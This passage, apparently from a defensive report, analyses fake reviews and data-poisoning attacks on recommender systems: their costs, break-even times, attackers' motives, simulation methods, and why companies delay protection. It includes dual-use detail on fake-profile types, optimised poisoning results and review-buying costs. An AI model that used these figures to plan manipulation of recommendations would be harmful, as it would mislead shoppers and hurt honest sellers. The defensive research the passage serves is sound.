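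Filler items can make the rule much stronger. *Ready for Emerging Threats to Recommender Systems?*, a 2021 paper on generating fake profiles, points out that rating many items is expensive when each rating requires a purchase. If every profile in the example needed 30 filler ratings as well as the target rating, and each of the 31 purchases had a net cost of $8, the attack would cost $50,000 and take more than four and a half years to break even. This estimate holds only if the system ignores ratings from people who have not bought the item and attackers cannot return the goods.

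### What fake reviews earned

He and colleagues observed that in the weeks after sellers began recruiting paid reviewers, the number of new reviews nearly doubled and the average weekly rating rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars. Estimated sales rose from about 16 units a week to about 20, but not all of that increase is gain, because some of the orders came from the paid reviewers themselves. Many sellers also cut prices and advertised more at the same time.

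To isolate the effect of the reviews, the researchers used Amazon's mass deletion of reviews in mid-March 2020. The sellers of 74 products had begun recruiting reviewers around that date, so they got little or no benefit from the reviews. The sales rank of these products worsened by about 22%, while that of products promoted at other times improved by about 16%. This is good evidence that the reviews raised sales. It does not establish how much profit the sellers made, because sales rank does not give the number of units sold and the researchers did not see the sellers' accounts.

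Amazon eventually removed about 43% of all reviews for the products in the study, but half of the deletions came more than 53 days after the review appeared. In the invented example, an attack that needed only accounts would have earned back four times its cost in 53 days, while one that also needed purchases would still have been losing money.

The calculation assumes a constant daily gain, but the benefits on Amazon faded at different speeds. The boost to ratings disappeared within two to four weeks, while the products' improved position in search results had not substantially reversed two months after recruitment stopped. An operator who deletes fake reviews but leaves the resulting rank in place has undone only part of the attack. If the $30 daily gain in the example halved after two weeks, the attack with purchases would take 119 days to break even instead of 67.

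*Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, the researchers' summary of the work, reports that average weekly ratings fell from 4.4 to 4.1 stars in the eight weeks after recruitment ended, as disappointed customers left one-star reviews. Sales also fell. These declines would matter to a seller who hopes to build up a product over years, but much less to one who can drop it and list another.

### The expected penalty

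The expected penalty is the chance of being caught multiplied by the loss that follows. There is some evidence of that loss from Yelp, which puts a prominent warning on the pages of businesses it suspects of manipulating reviews, usually for about 90 days. A George Mason University study found that these businesses lost customers' trust, as Scripps News reported in *Why fake positive reviews may hurt businesses more than help* (2026). The headline overstates the finding, because the harm fell on businesses that Yelp had publicly flagged, and the study provides little evidence about those that bought reviews and escaped notice.

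A working paper, *How Fake Review Alerts Help the Platform* (2026), also found that consumers penalised businesses with fake review alerts, and that the platforms' reputations improved. This offers some reassurance to operators who worry that admitting to fake reviews will drive users away.

Suppose a warning would cost a business $50 a day for 90 days, or $4,500, and one attacker in ten receives one. The expected penalty is then $450, which, added to the $400 for accounts, raises the break-even time from 13 days to 28. If only one attacker in a hundred is caught, the expected penalty falls to $45 and has almost no effect, so even a severe penalty does little when detection is poor.

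Fines work the same way but reach fewer people. The New York investigation ended with 19 companies paying $350,000 in total, an average of about $18,000 each. In December 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission sent warning letters about possible violations of its rule on consumer reviews, as Hinch Newman's *FTC Warns Businesses to Comply with the Agency’s Consumer Review Rule* describes. Foreign sellers have less to fear from either authority. In their study, He and colleagues traced the owners of about 70% of the products, and 84% of those were in mainland China.

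### What language models make cheaper

Language models make content cheaper to produce. Some evidence comes from Italy, where ChatGPT was unavailable for about four weeks in 2023. Gu and Spann compared reviews of 1,930 Italian hotels with reviews of 2,979 hotels in four countries without the restriction. Market Business News' *Hotel reviews changed when ChatGPT became available, study of Italian ban finds* reports that access to ChatGPT was associated with more and longer reviews. This suggests that writing had become easier, but many of the reviews may have come from real guests who used ChatGPT to describe their stay.

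Better text may also increase the attacker's gain. HealthDay's *Fake Doctor Reviews Look More Trustworthy Than Real Ones, Study Finds* (2026) describes a study of 35,000 reviews from India. Clinic staff and doctors had faked more than 8,300 of them. The fakes contained more detail about symptoms and treatment than real patients' reviews, and readers voted them more helpful. People wrote these reviews between 2015 and 2017, before chatbots were common. A language model can now supply that kind of detail for almost nothing.

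Other costs have changed much less. An attacker still needs phone numbers, and still has to place an order before posting a review that requires one. If free text saved the full $1.80 that a review costs on social media, the $19.37 review in the table above would cost only about 9% less. Attacks that use views or clicks contain no text, so this saving does not apply to them.

An attack also still takes time. Irem Onder, who analysed five million Yelp reviews, argues that a convincing paragraph can be produced quickly, while an account history that looks natural takes time and coordination. The Brighter Side of News' *Yelp study finds reviewer behavior outperforms text as an anomaly signal* notes that her data end in January 2022 and so do not test reviews written with current chatbots. Her argument still suggests that operators could get lasting protection by giving little weight to new accounts,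 since this makes the attacker wait however good the writing is.

### Whether attackers wait for an accurate model

A more accurate model can make an attack profitable sooner. Users are more likely to click on recommendations that suit them, and if past suggestions were good, they may buy the next one with less checking. Doubling the click rate halves the break-even time. This gives some support to the idea that attacks begin only once a model is accurate enough to be valuable. If that were true, an operator could postpone protection until then.

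An experiment with 10,000 people in the United Kingdom supports the part of the argument about trust. They shopped on an imitation of Amazon, where some saw fake reviews or inflated ratings. Axios' *Fake online reviews lead shoppers to overpay, new study says* (2022) reports that fake written reviews made people 7 percentage points more likely to choose a poor product. Frequent Amazon users were more susceptible to the false ratings, and researcher Robert Metcalfe suggested that they shop faster and trust the site more. However, the experiment did not vary any recommender's accuracy, so the trust could have come from habit or a familiar design instead.

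The best-known case against the idea is The Shed at Dulwich, a restaurant that did not exist. In 2017 the writer Oobah Butler listed the garden shed he lived in on TripAdvisor as an exclusive restaurant. Southwark News reports that an address, a £10 phone and a website were enough for TripAdvisor to verify it. Fake reviews helped it reach first place among London's 18,092 restaurants about six months after listing, according to Newstalk's *Garden shed becomes top rated restaurant in London*. It stayed there for two weeks, according to Hot Dinners' *The shed in Dulwich*.

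The Caterer's *Man's garden shed becomes London's best restaurant after tricking TripAdvisor* reports TripAdvisor's reply that usually only journalists create fake restaurants, since nobody else has a reason to. The calculation partly supports this, because a restaurant that serves no meals has no margin, so the daily gain is zero. But a real restaurant could profit from the same fake reviews, and Butler had earlier written such reviews for restaurants at £10. His success shows that a crude ranking can be manipulated and that people will act on it, but one journalist's stunt is not evidence of how often businesses do the same.

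The trade in reviews is better evidence on that point. An average star rating doesn't predict what a particular user will like, yet thousands of sellers pay to change it. Traffic can easily affect an attacker's earnings more than accuracy does. With the purchase rate and margin from the example, an accurate recommender that gives the target 300 extra impressions a day at a 4% click rate earns the attacker $6 a day. A crude bestseller list that gives it 30,000 extra impressions a day at a 1% click rate earns $150 a day.

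Whether an attack pays depends on how much fake reviews influence customers' choices, as well as how many customers see them. In *Fake It Till You Make It*, Luca and Zervas (2016) used the restaurant reviews that Yelp's filter had set aside, about 16% of the total, as a proxy for fakes. These were more common for independent restaurants than for chains, whose customers already know what to expect and rely less on reviews. Both kinds of restaurant appear on the same site, so differences in the site's accuracy cannot explain the gap. Chains may also avoid fraud to protect a valuable name, and the filter makes mistakes. Still, He and colleagues saw a similar pattern on Amazon, where almost none of the sellers buying reviews were well-known brands.

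Greater accuracy probably makes a recommender more attractive to attackers when it brings in more users or leads users to follow more of its suggestions. Nothing in the evidence suggests that a model must reach a particular level of accuracy before it attracts attacks. None of these studies tested this directly by following a platform's accuracy and the attacks on it over time. Until one does, an operator can judge the risk better from the number of impressions the recommendations provide, and the share that end in a purchase, than from the model's error rate.

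### Motives that the sum leaves out

Some attackers earn money without selling anything to the platform's users. The Irish Times' *‘Reviews are a big part of our industry’* (2026) describes a business in Cork that stopped using a marketing agency and received ten negative reviews within an hour. The agency then offered to remove them for €3,000. At $1.80 a review, the ten would have cost $18, so an extortionist could profit even if more than a hundred owners refused for every one who paid. The profit depends on frightening an owner into paying and hardly at all on impressions or click rates, so a small site with little traffic can still be worth attacking.

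A rival's gain from an attack depends on where the lost customers go. If a town has only two wedding photographers, most customers who reject one will probably hire the other, whereas one of hundreds of sellers on Amazon would gain very little from attacking another. An attack also costs less on some sites, and only a dollar or two where reviews don't require a purchase. Global News quotes Kay Dean, a former federal prosecutor who investigates fake reviews, as saying that some marketing firms keep networks of profiles that post negative reviews.

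Some people post fake reviews out of anger and expect no financial return. In another case in The Irish Times, a physiotherapist left a one-star review of an osteopath's business because the osteopath had criticised him. The physiotherapist promised a professional conduct committee that he would not do it again, but he did. This takes only one account and a few minutes, so making accounts more expensive will not prevent it.

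Political campaigns want attention or votes, which have no margin to put into the formula. The University of Cambridge researchers examined prices in the 30 days before 61 national elections. The price of a fake account rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, probably because influence campaigns needed accounts with local phone numbers. They found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in one country can easily be used in another. A stable price there does not rule out political demand. For a video or news service, an approaching election is a reason to expect attacks that would be unprofitable by the formula.

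Protest is harder to classify, because many of the people involved mean what they post. In review bombing, a business may receive a flood of reviews after a political or cultural controversy from people who have never been there. Rutgers University's *Not All “Review Bombing” Is Bad for Business* describes research by Will Payne, who found that strict moderation can remove reasonable opinions and context that customers use to decide where to spend their money. An operator could leave such reviews visible but exclude them from the recommender's training data, since they express a view of the business's conduct and carry little information about who would enjoy its food.

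Some fake activity may have no motive connected with the item. A bookshop and café in Halifax, Canada, received a five-star review praising a mushroom quesadilla that it does not sell, and its owner told Global News that she did not know why. The café may have been a filler item for an account meant to promote something else. An operator who considers only who benefits from each fake review could then accuse the café, which did not pay for the review or want it.

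## Measuring how far fake profiles can move the recommendations

The break-even calculation depends on how many extra impressions an attack would bring. An operator can't look this number up, but can estimate it by simulating attacks on a copy of the platform's data. The operator adds invented profiles to the copy, retrains the recommender and compares the new recommendations with the old ones. Real users never see the results, so the test can't harm them.

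### Running the simulation

1. Copy the behaviour data and set aside part of it, such as a fifth of the genuine ratings. The model doesn't train on this part, so the operator can use it to check accuracy.
2. Train the recommender several times without fake profiles, changing only the random numbers that training starts from. Save every genuine user's predictions and lists. The differences between these runs show how much recommendations vary without an attack.
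3. Choose target items at random from each quarter of the catalogue, ranked by popularity, and include some new items that nobody has rated. To test demotion, choose items that already appear on many lists.
4. Create fake profiles of the random, average, bandwagon and segment types, each about as long as a typical genuine profile.
5. Add the profiles in growing numbers, such as 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 3% of genuine users, and retrain each time.
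6. Compare the results for genuine users only. Look separately at popular items, obscure items and the audience the attacker wants to reach.

*Towards Robust Recommendation* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes ShillingREC, a public software library of common attack and recommendation models that an operator can use for such tests. On a system that counts joint visits, the operator would add fake visits instead of ratings and recalculate the lists of related items.

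The break-even calculation uses this result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a site shows 100,000 ten-item lists a day and an attack puts the target on an extra 3% of them. The target then gains up to 3,000 impressions a day, the figure in the earlier example. It gains fewer if some users don't look at all ten items.

### Three ways to measure the effect

Prediction shift is the average change in the predicted ratings of the target items:

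prediction shift = Σ (prediction after attack − prediction before) ÷ number of predictions

The sum includes every pairing of a genuine user with a target item. This measure suits a site that displays a predicted rating when someone looks up an item. It works less well for a list of suggestions, because it counts all changes of the same size equally. If a prediction rises from 2 to 3, the item will probably stay off the list, whereas a rise from 4 to 5 may put it at the top.

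For lists, a better measure is top-N occupancy:

top-N occupancy = target items in the first N places of all genuine users' lists ÷ number of genuine users

With one target, the occupancy is the share of users who have it on their list, which many papers call the hit ratio. Lam and Riedl introduced the measure and added a rule for ties. In their example, one target is second on a five-item list, and another ties with two ordinary items for the last two places. The tied target has a two-in-three chance of appearing, so the occupancy is 1 + 0.67 = 1.67.

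N should reflect how far down the list users look. In the logs of 137,991 MovieLens recommendation searches, the median search ended at 40 films, so Lam and Riedl set N to 40. A shop that shows six products beneath each item would use 6.

Mean absolute error, or MAE, is the average gap between predicted and actual ratings:

MAE = Σ |predicted rating − actual rating| ÷ number of ratings set aside

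MAE measures the accuracy of the whole system, so it is useful for judging how much an attack or a defence harms recommendations in general. A service that learns from clicks may not predict ratings, in which case it can set aside the last item each user chose and check how often that item appears on the user's recommendation list.

### An early experiment on film ratings

The experiment that Lam and Riedl published in 2004 is still a clear example of the method, although many services have since replaced the algorithms they tested. Their data contained 999,799 ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users. Their 22 target films included one that nobody had rated and one with 2,654 ratings.

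The 24 experiments covered every combination of two algorithms (user-based and item-based), two profile types (random and average), two goals (promotion and demotion) and three attack sizes (25, 50 and 100 fake profiles). The table gives the results for 100 profiles, equal to 1.3% of the number of genuine users. A positive prediction shift means predictions moved in the direction the attacker wanted.

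| Algorithm | Goal | Profile type | Prediction shift | Change in top-40 occupancy | Rise in MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-based | Promotion | Random | 0.83 | +1,649% | 0.009 |
| User-based | Promotion | Average | 1.30 | +1,918% | 0.019 |
| User-based | Demotion | Random | 0.76 | −32% | 0.010 |
| User-based | Demotion | Average | 0.96 | −75% | 0.023 |
| Item-based | Promotion | Random | 0.07 | +229% | 0.004 |
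| Item-based | Promotion | Average | 0.47 | +117% | 0.010 |
| Item-based | Demotion | Random | −0.09 | +333% | 0.004 |
| Item-based | Demotion | Average | 0.36 | −71% | 0.014 |

Under the user-based method, 100 average profiles promoting the 22 target films raised their mean number in the top 40 from 0.57 to about 11.5, more than a quarter of the list. Even 25 profiles raised the mean by 1,286%. Under the item-based method, the mean started at 0.24, and the most successful promotion raised it only to about 0.8.

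Which attack looks worse depends on the measure. Against the item-based method, average profiles moved predictions almost seven times as far as random profiles did, but random profiles put more target films on the recommendation lists. An operator who checked only the prediction shift would have underestimated the random profiles.

Random profiles meant to demote films under the item-based method made those films appear more often instead. Lam and Riedl could not fully explain this, but in small examples they saw an attack raise an item for some users and lower it for others. They also checked whether the user-based method did badly because it kept only 20 neighbours. With 500 neighbours, the results were very similar and the system was slightly easier to attack.

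MAE never rose by more than 0.023. It is a weak sign of an attack because the target films account for so few of the ratings. The 22 targets had about 10,000 genuine ratings between them, or 1% of the total, so if the error on each of those ratings grew by 1.3 points, MAE would rise by only 0.013. The rest of the observed increase presumably came from other films, whose predictions the filler ratings also disturbed. For a single target with 100 ratings, a 1.3-point increase in error would add about 0.0001 to MAE. Still, some of the rises matched the improvements that researchers consider significant when they compare algorithms, so Lam and Riedl did not rule out MAE for detecting some attacks.

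The 100 fake profiles made up only 1.3% of users, but each rated every film. Together they added 340,400 ratings, about a quarter of all the ratings in the altered data. Lam and Riedl acknowledged that an operator could easily spot accounts with so many ratings. Their experiment is therefore better evidence of how the two algorithms react to fake ratings than of what an attacker could do unnoticed.

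### Which items move most easily

Obscure films were the easiest to promote under the user-based method. When Lam and Riedl added 100 average profiles, popularity explained about 87% of the variation in how much the target films' occupancy rose. New items are especially exposed because they have few ratings and sellers are keen to promote them. Popularity had no such effect under the item-based method.

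A film's average rating was closely related to its prediction shift under both methods, but not to the change in its occupancy. The spread of its ratings made no difference to either measure, although the researchers had expected disagreement among viewers to make a film easier to manipulate. These findings come from only 22 films on one site, so operators should check whether they hold for their own catalogue.

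### How the size and density of the data matter

The same attack can have very different effects on different data. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Recommender Systems* (Merra, 2021) ran 97,200 simulations to find out why. The simulations used 600 samples from each of three datasets: MovieLens film ratings, Yelp business ratings and Last.fm music listening. Each sample had at most 2,500 users and 2,500 items, and the targets came equally from all four quarters of the popularity range.

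The table shows how many percentage points the top-ten hit ratio rose for a typical sample from each dataset when random profiles amounted to 1% of users.

| Dataset | User-based | Item-based | Matrix factorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 18 | 26 | 48 |
| Yelp | 61 | 61 | 52 |
| Last.fm | 72 | 72 | 69 |

With user-based filtering, the effect on MovieLens was only a quarter as large as on Last.fm, so an operator who relied on the MovieLens result would underestimate the effect on Last.fm. The item-based method was no safer here than the user-based one, contrary to Lam and Riedl's main recommendation. The two studies used different versions of the formulas and very different amounts of data, which may explain the disagreement. Either way, an operator has reason to test the item-based method before trusting it.

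Merra then looked for features of the data that could explain the differences. The clearest was density, the share of possible user-item pairs that have a rating. Denser data usually made attacks less effective, probably because more genuine ratings make it easier to identify users with similar tastes. With the three datasets combined, doubling the density was associated with a fall in the effect of random profiles of about 22 percentage points for the user-based method, 17 for the item-based method and 8 for matrix factorisation. On Yelp data, however, five of the six profile types that Merra tested worked better against matrix factorisation when the samples were denser.

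Attacks also tended to work better when there were more users per item, perhaps because fewer items competed for the ten places. When that ratio doubled, attacks using random profiles gained three to six points. Larger samples generally made the user-based and item-based methods harder to attack, but the pattern for matrix factorisation was less consistent.

The samples had at most 2,500 users, so 1% meant no more than 25 fake profiles. An operator can't use the percentages to predict the effect on a site with millions of users, but can use them to help choose test data. The full dataset is best. If it is too large, a sample should have a similar density and a similar number of users per item. A sample of only the most active customers would be denser than the full data and would probably make the system look safer than it is.

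### Sequential and neural recommenders

Textbook profiles can fail almost completely against newer systems that are still vulnerable to other attacks. In *Diversity-aware Dual-promotion Poisoning Attack on Sequential Recommendation*, Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested two neural models that predict a user's next choice from the order of earlier ones. They used Amazon data on beauty products, sports goods and toys, with 19,000 to 36,000 users in each set. The fake users numbered 1% of the genuine ones, had histories of average length and promoted one unpopular item.

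Random and bandwagon profiles put the target in the top ten of fewer than 0.1% of users. The researchers' own attack, which used a practice model to choose the items in each fake history, reached about 3% to 6% of users. In one test on beauty products, about 220 fake users with roughly nine interactions each got the target into the top ten of about 960 real users. The attacker had seen only 10% of the real interactions. The attack also worked when the practice model and the system under attack differed in design, though it reached somewhat fewer users.

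The *AlignPoison* experiments on generative recommenders found a similar gap. Operators of sequential or generative recommenders should therefore treat the result for textbook profiles as a minimum. A team with the necessary skills can add a published optimised attack to the simulation.

Accuracy was again a poor guide to whether an attack had worked. In the same test on beauty products, the share of users whose actual next item appeared in their top ten recommendations fell from 7.7% to 7.3% under both the optimised attack and random profiles, even though the random profiles promoted the target to almost nobody.

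Operators need absolute figures as well as percentage changes, as earlier work on a neural recommender shows. In *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021) reported that an optimised attack with 5% fake users made the system recommend unpopular items to about 52.6 times more users in a Last.fm dataset. That multiple means little without the starting share of users. On a larger MovieLens dataset, the attack put randomly chosen target items on the recommendation lists of just under 1% of users.

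### Errors that overstate the danger

Many experiments give the attacker too much information. In *On the Feasibility of Crawling-based Attacks against Recommender Systems*, Aiolli, Conti and colleagues point out that most of the literature assumes the attacker has access to every rating. They simulated attackers who had to collect public ratings page by page. These attackers could identify up to 65% of the most similar users or items on a mid-size dataset, and up to 90% on a small one. This was usually not enough for a successful attack with standard profiles, although some attacks might work on small datasets.

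Incomplete information is less of an obstacle to an optimised attack. When the attacker in Huang and colleagues' experiment knew only 30% of the ratings, the share of users reached on the larger MovieLens dataset fell from 0.99% to 0.92%. That attacker had a large share of fake users, 5%, but Zhao and colleagues' attack worked with less data and fewer fakes. An operator can measure how much protection hidden data provides by running the simulation with full knowledge, then with only what the public site displays, and comparing the results.

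A simulation also overstates the danger if it puts every fake profile straight into the training data, so the operator can run the fakes through the platform's own filters before retraining. Huang and colleagues did something similar with a detector for unusual rating patterns. It caught the fakes from older attacks but missed about 30% of those from the optimised attack, and that attack remained effective. The unfiltered result is still worth keeping as an estimate of the effect if the filters fail.

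The model under test may be only one part of the recommender. *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (Zou and Sun, 2025) explains that large services often select a rough set of candidates quickly, then rank and reorder them in later stages. A target that gets through the first stage may drop out later, for example because it is out of stock, but a test of the first stage alone would count it as a success for the attacker. The operator should run the complete sequence where possible and measure the lists that users would receive.

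### Errors that understate the danger or could go either way

Researchers often clean their data in ways that remove the easiest targets. Zhao and colleagues followed the common practice of excluding users and items with fewer than five interactions. But new accounts were the easiest to mislead in the field tests on YouTube, and obscure films were the easiest to promote in the user-based experiment. If an operator copies this practice, the simulation won't measure how fake profiles affect new accounts or obscure items.

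Fake profiles already in the original data cause another hidden error. The "before" lists then include the effect of a real attack, so the simulation measures only what further fakes would add. Lam and Riedl searched MovieLens for signs of false ratings because a long-standing user was convinced that people were shilling new films. They found no evidence of it, but a shop with thousands of competing sellers has less reason to assume its data is clean.

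Simulations also leave out how real users react. Lam and Riedl cite an experiment by Cosley and colleagues in which people tended to rate films closer to the predictions they saw, even when the researchers had manipulated them. If the same happened during an attack, genuine ratings would reinforce the false ones, and some of the effect would last after the operator deleted the fake profiles. One-star reviews from disappointed customers, like those on Amazon, can have the opposite effect. Retraining once on a fixed copy can't show which reaction would be stronger, so the operator would need evidence from the live service.

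Recommendations vary from one training run to the next, so comparing single runs can overstate or understate the effect of fake profiles. Suppose an item appears on 0.2% of lists in one run and 0.6% in another, with no attack in either (the numbers are invented). If the operator trained once before adding fakes and once after, a rise from 0.2% to 0.6% could be pure chance, and chance could also hide a real effect of that size. Zhao and colleagues averaged five runs of each experiment. An operator should also repeat the test with different target items, because an unusually obscure or popular target can distort the result no matter how many times the model is trained.

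## Why protection is usually planned too late

An operator can run these simulations and plan protection before any attacker appears. Interviews and surveys suggest that few companies with machine-learning systems have prepared that early. Almost all of this research covers machine learning in general, so it is only indirect evidence about recommenders. Some of the likely causes of delay are also supported more by reasoning than by data.

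### What companies report about their own protection

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed 28 organisations on behalf of Microsoft, speaking at each to a developer who built models and the person responsible for security. Of the 25 organisations that gave a clear answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to protect their machine-learning systems. When asked which attack would hurt them most, 10 chose data poisoning, more than any other attack. Yet only 6 of the 28 were ready to assign staff to such attacks. One security analyst, whose daily worries were phishing and malware, said the subject looked "futuristic".

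Most of these organisations worked in fields such as cybersecurity, health care and finance, where one would expect better protection than in an ordinary shop. The sample included no startups, even though the question of when to begin protection matters most to young companies.

For *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) anonymously surveyed 139 practitioners, many of them contacted through online communities. About 17% said that somebody had got round an AI system at their workplace. However, only five people described an attack on machine learning itself, and only two of those attacks involved poisoning. One description was vague. The other was about workers hired to label training data, who stalled or sabotaged the job because they feared automation would replace them.

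Organisations had more safeguards, such as documentation and incident response plans, if they had already experienced a circumvention, thought one likely, or had used machine learning for longer. The number of employees made no significant difference. The link with past circumventions is the nearest thing to direct evidence that companies wait for an attack before they prepare, but it is not conclusive. The questionnaire recorded each organisation only once, and organisations with more safeguards may notice more attacks.

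Both studies are now dated, and newer surveys give a mixed picture. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) found that the share of organisations with a process for assessing the security of their AI tools rose from 37% to 64% in one year. The survey had 804 respondents in 92 countries, including executives, academics and public officials, according to AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences*. DSIT and the Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), an official survey of a representative sample, found that only 24% of UK businesses using, adopting or considering AI had security practices for its risks. This lower figure may be partly because businesses still considering AI have little to protect yet.

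*AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, says the gap between AI adoption and readiness to secure it is widening. But it cites the World Economic Forum's figure of 37%, which the Forum had replaced six months earlier. Companies seem to be catching up on AI security in general. None of these surveys covered fake profiles, so a company could answer "yes" to every question and still train its recommender on every click it receives.

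### Measures that hide an attack

A team that watches only overall accuracy will probably miss a promotion attack, since even the heavy attacks that Lam and Riedl simulated never raised MAE by more than 0.023. Overall accuracy is more useful for detecting sabotage. Felice Merra, whose simulations appear above, discussed sabotage on the recommender systems podcast Recsperts. The example was a video service that fed false data to a rival to spoil its recommendations.

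The figures managers care about can even improve during an attack. Zou and Sun reviewed 228 papers on recommenders that companies had tested on real users, and found that shops mostly aim for purchases and total sales value, while video, news and music services aim for clicks and time spent. These figures include fake clicks unless somebody removes them, and may include refunded purchases.

Companies usually choose between two versions of a recommender with an A/B test, which shows each version to a random group of users. Fake accounts can bias the result even when they are split evenly between the groups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each version gets 100,000 genuine clicks. The old version rarely shows the attacker's item and gets 500 fake clicks, while the new one shows it often and gets 2,000. The new version appears to be 1.5% better, although genuine users clicked equally often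 on both. Zou and Sun note that even a 1% improvement can be worth a lot of money on a large service, so the team might well release the new version and be praised for it.

If the team later filtered out the fake clicks, its total would fall by about 2%, and a manager who did not know the reason would think the filter had made the product worse. None of the papers measured how often this happens, so the effect on a real team's figures is unknown. A team can check for the problem by recalculating its last reported gain without the accounts that the company has since closed for abuse. If the team's records can't be matched to those accounts, it cannot tell how much of the gain was genuine.

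### Losses that nobody can price

A manager who has to justify spending on protection needs to know how often attacks happen and what each one costs, but few companies have records of either. Even the experts who examined Taobao's click data left 96% of the links unlabelled.

Protection is planned late partly because attacks and ordinary faults can look alike. One respondent told Grosse and colleagues about a model that got worse after a single family of malware flooded its training data. This looked like poisoning, but a badly configured filter had caused it. An engineer can just as easily mistake an attack for a fault. If an unpopular product suddenly appears on thousands of lists, the engineer may blame the latest update and never look for fake accounts.

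Public estimates of the loss from fake reviews are of little help. On Data Skeptic, Aditya Chichani, an engineer at Walmart, cited a report that about 4% of reviews are fake, and said this translates to around $800 billion of annual sales in the United States. If $800 billion were 4% of sales, total sales would be $20 trillion, far more than Americans spend online. It's unclear what the figure was meant to measure, but it can't be the loss from fake reviews, because customers would have bought many of the same products anyway.

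Without a record, people rely on their impressions. About half of the practitioners in the study by Grosse and colleagues thought an attack on their AI systems in the next year was unlikely or very unlikely, and 17% thought it likely or very likely. The most common reason they gave for dismissing poisoning was that no outsider could reach their training data. That may be true of a hospital that trains a model on its own clinical studies, but a recommender takes its training data from anybody who opens an account, and sometimes from visitors who don't. The next most common reasons were that the attack did not fit how they used the model and that nobody would have a motive, but sellers have a motive in any shop where they compete.

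Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 practitioners for *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* and also identified the inability to assess the risk as one of the main barriers to defending machine learning. Hype adds to the problem. According to the summary of a 2020 Black Hat talk, *Practical Defenses Against Adversarial Machine Learning*, it has reduced the discussion to tricks such as making software confuse blueberry muffins with chihuahuas. The speakers had instead studied real attacks, including attacks on recommendation engines.

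An operator has this problem if its list of past attacks is empty and nobody can say who looked for them. A small search that finds nothing is only slightly better. If attackers were promoting 3,000 of a shop's 100,000 products, a careful check of 100 randomly chosen products would still find none of them about one time in twenty.

### Growth pays before security does

Delay can also be a deliberate choice. In his 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard*, Ross Anderson argued that insecure systems often result more from incentives than from bad engineering. In many technology markets, a product becomes more valuable as more people use it, the first copy costs far more than later ones, and customers find it expensive to switch. One company tends to dominate such markets, so being early is very valuable. Anderson considered the resulting attitude, "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right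 by version 3", perfectly rational for the company.

The argument applies well to collaborative filtering because it also improves as more people use it. A young service needs ratings and clicks before it can recommend anything useful, and each check on new accounts turns away some honest people. A founder choosing between a simpler sign-up page and a stricter one can measure the lost sign-ups within a week, but may never learn how many fake profiles the stricter page would have stopped.

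Anderson's other argument is about who pays when protection fails. When a customer in the United States disputed a cash machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the burden of proof was on the customer, and meeting it was nearly impossible. Banks there became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud, although they spent less on security.

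On a shopping site, a customer who follows a manipulated recommendation gets a poor product, and an honest seller loses the sale. The site collects its commission either way. It suffers if enough customers lose trust and leave, as Merra pointed out, but that loss comes later and is hard to trace to any one attack. Anderson wrote about banking and software, and nobody appears to have compared recommender operators that bear the losses with those that don't. The argument is a good explanation of why delay could be rational, but it isn't evidence of how much delay these incentives cause.

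Microsoft's history shows how "version 3" can work out. Siva Kumar and colleagues recall that in 2001 the Code Red worm spread through an error in a single line of its web-server software. In January 2002, Microsoft stopped developing new software for two months to fix known security bugs, and the routine checks that grew out of this work became standard in the industry. Reported vulnerabilities fell by 45% between Windows XP and Windows Vista. A recommender is harder to fix this way because corrected code replaces the faulty code, while a model retrained on the old behaviour data learns from the same fake profiles again.

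The operator can look for this cause in the launch plan, which usually gives a date or a number of users for each growth target. If protection against abuse is listed only for "later", with no date, user count or event that would trigger the work, other tasks will probably keep delaying it. The operator can also check which department pays for refunds and complaints after a bad recommendation. If it isn't the department that could prevent the damage, the people who could do so have little financial reason to.

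### Ranking and abuse work in separate teams

At a large company, the team that improves recommendations may be separate from the team that closes abusive accounts. The recommendation team wants as much behaviour data as it can get. The abuse team may measure its success by how many accounts it closes and never check how those accounts affected the recommendations. Both teams can then do their jobs well while the model keeps learning from accounts the company already knows are fake.

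We found no study of this arrangement at a recommender company, so the evidence comes from machine learning in general. Siva Kumar and colleagues described machine-learning systems as "illegible" to security analysts, who can't see how the systems operate. Many analysts also assumed that popular machine-learning software had already been tested against such attacks, because they were used to ordinary software from large companies. One organisation that rented its machine learning from a cloud provider expected the provider to make it robust. That assumption would be risky for a shop that rents a recommender, because the supplier can secure its own code but the shop decides who may open an account and which actions count.

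Training also seems to matter. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals and found that a background in security was associated with concern about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning alone was not. Twelve people are too few to settle the question, and the researchers recruited some of them at a conference in 2023. The larger study by Grosse and colleagues offers some support, since people who knew more about these attacks were more concerned about them. Fewer than a third of its respondents reported any such knowledge, while 82% reported knowledge of machine learning itself.

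Mink and colleagues found that people failed to add defences partly because they lacked knowledge, but also because organisational structures and goals discouraged them. Security training alone won't solve this if engineers' bonuses depend entirely on clicks.

A company can quickly check for the split between its ranking and abuse teams by asking them how many of the accounts closed for abuse last month still contribute to the recommendations. If the ranking team doesn't know which accounts were closed, and the abuse team doesn't know what the model trains on, each probably believes the other is dealing with the problem.

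### Research that treats recorded behaviour as genuine

Engineers tend to adopt models that did well in published comparisons. Zou and Sun observe that academic papers usually judge a recommender by its accuracy on public datasets. One common type of measure is precision, the share of recommended items that the user chose. In these measures, every recorded choice counts as a real preference. Researchers often call such data clean, but in most cases they have only assumed that it is.

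If the assumption is wrong, a model can score higher because it has learned an attack. Suppose 2% of the users in a test are fake accounts, and each one's last recorded action is a click on the same target item. A model that has learned to recommend the target to these accounts gains up to two percentage points. This would be a large gain in tests like those of Zhao and colleagues, whose model placed the next item in the top ten for only 7.7% of users.

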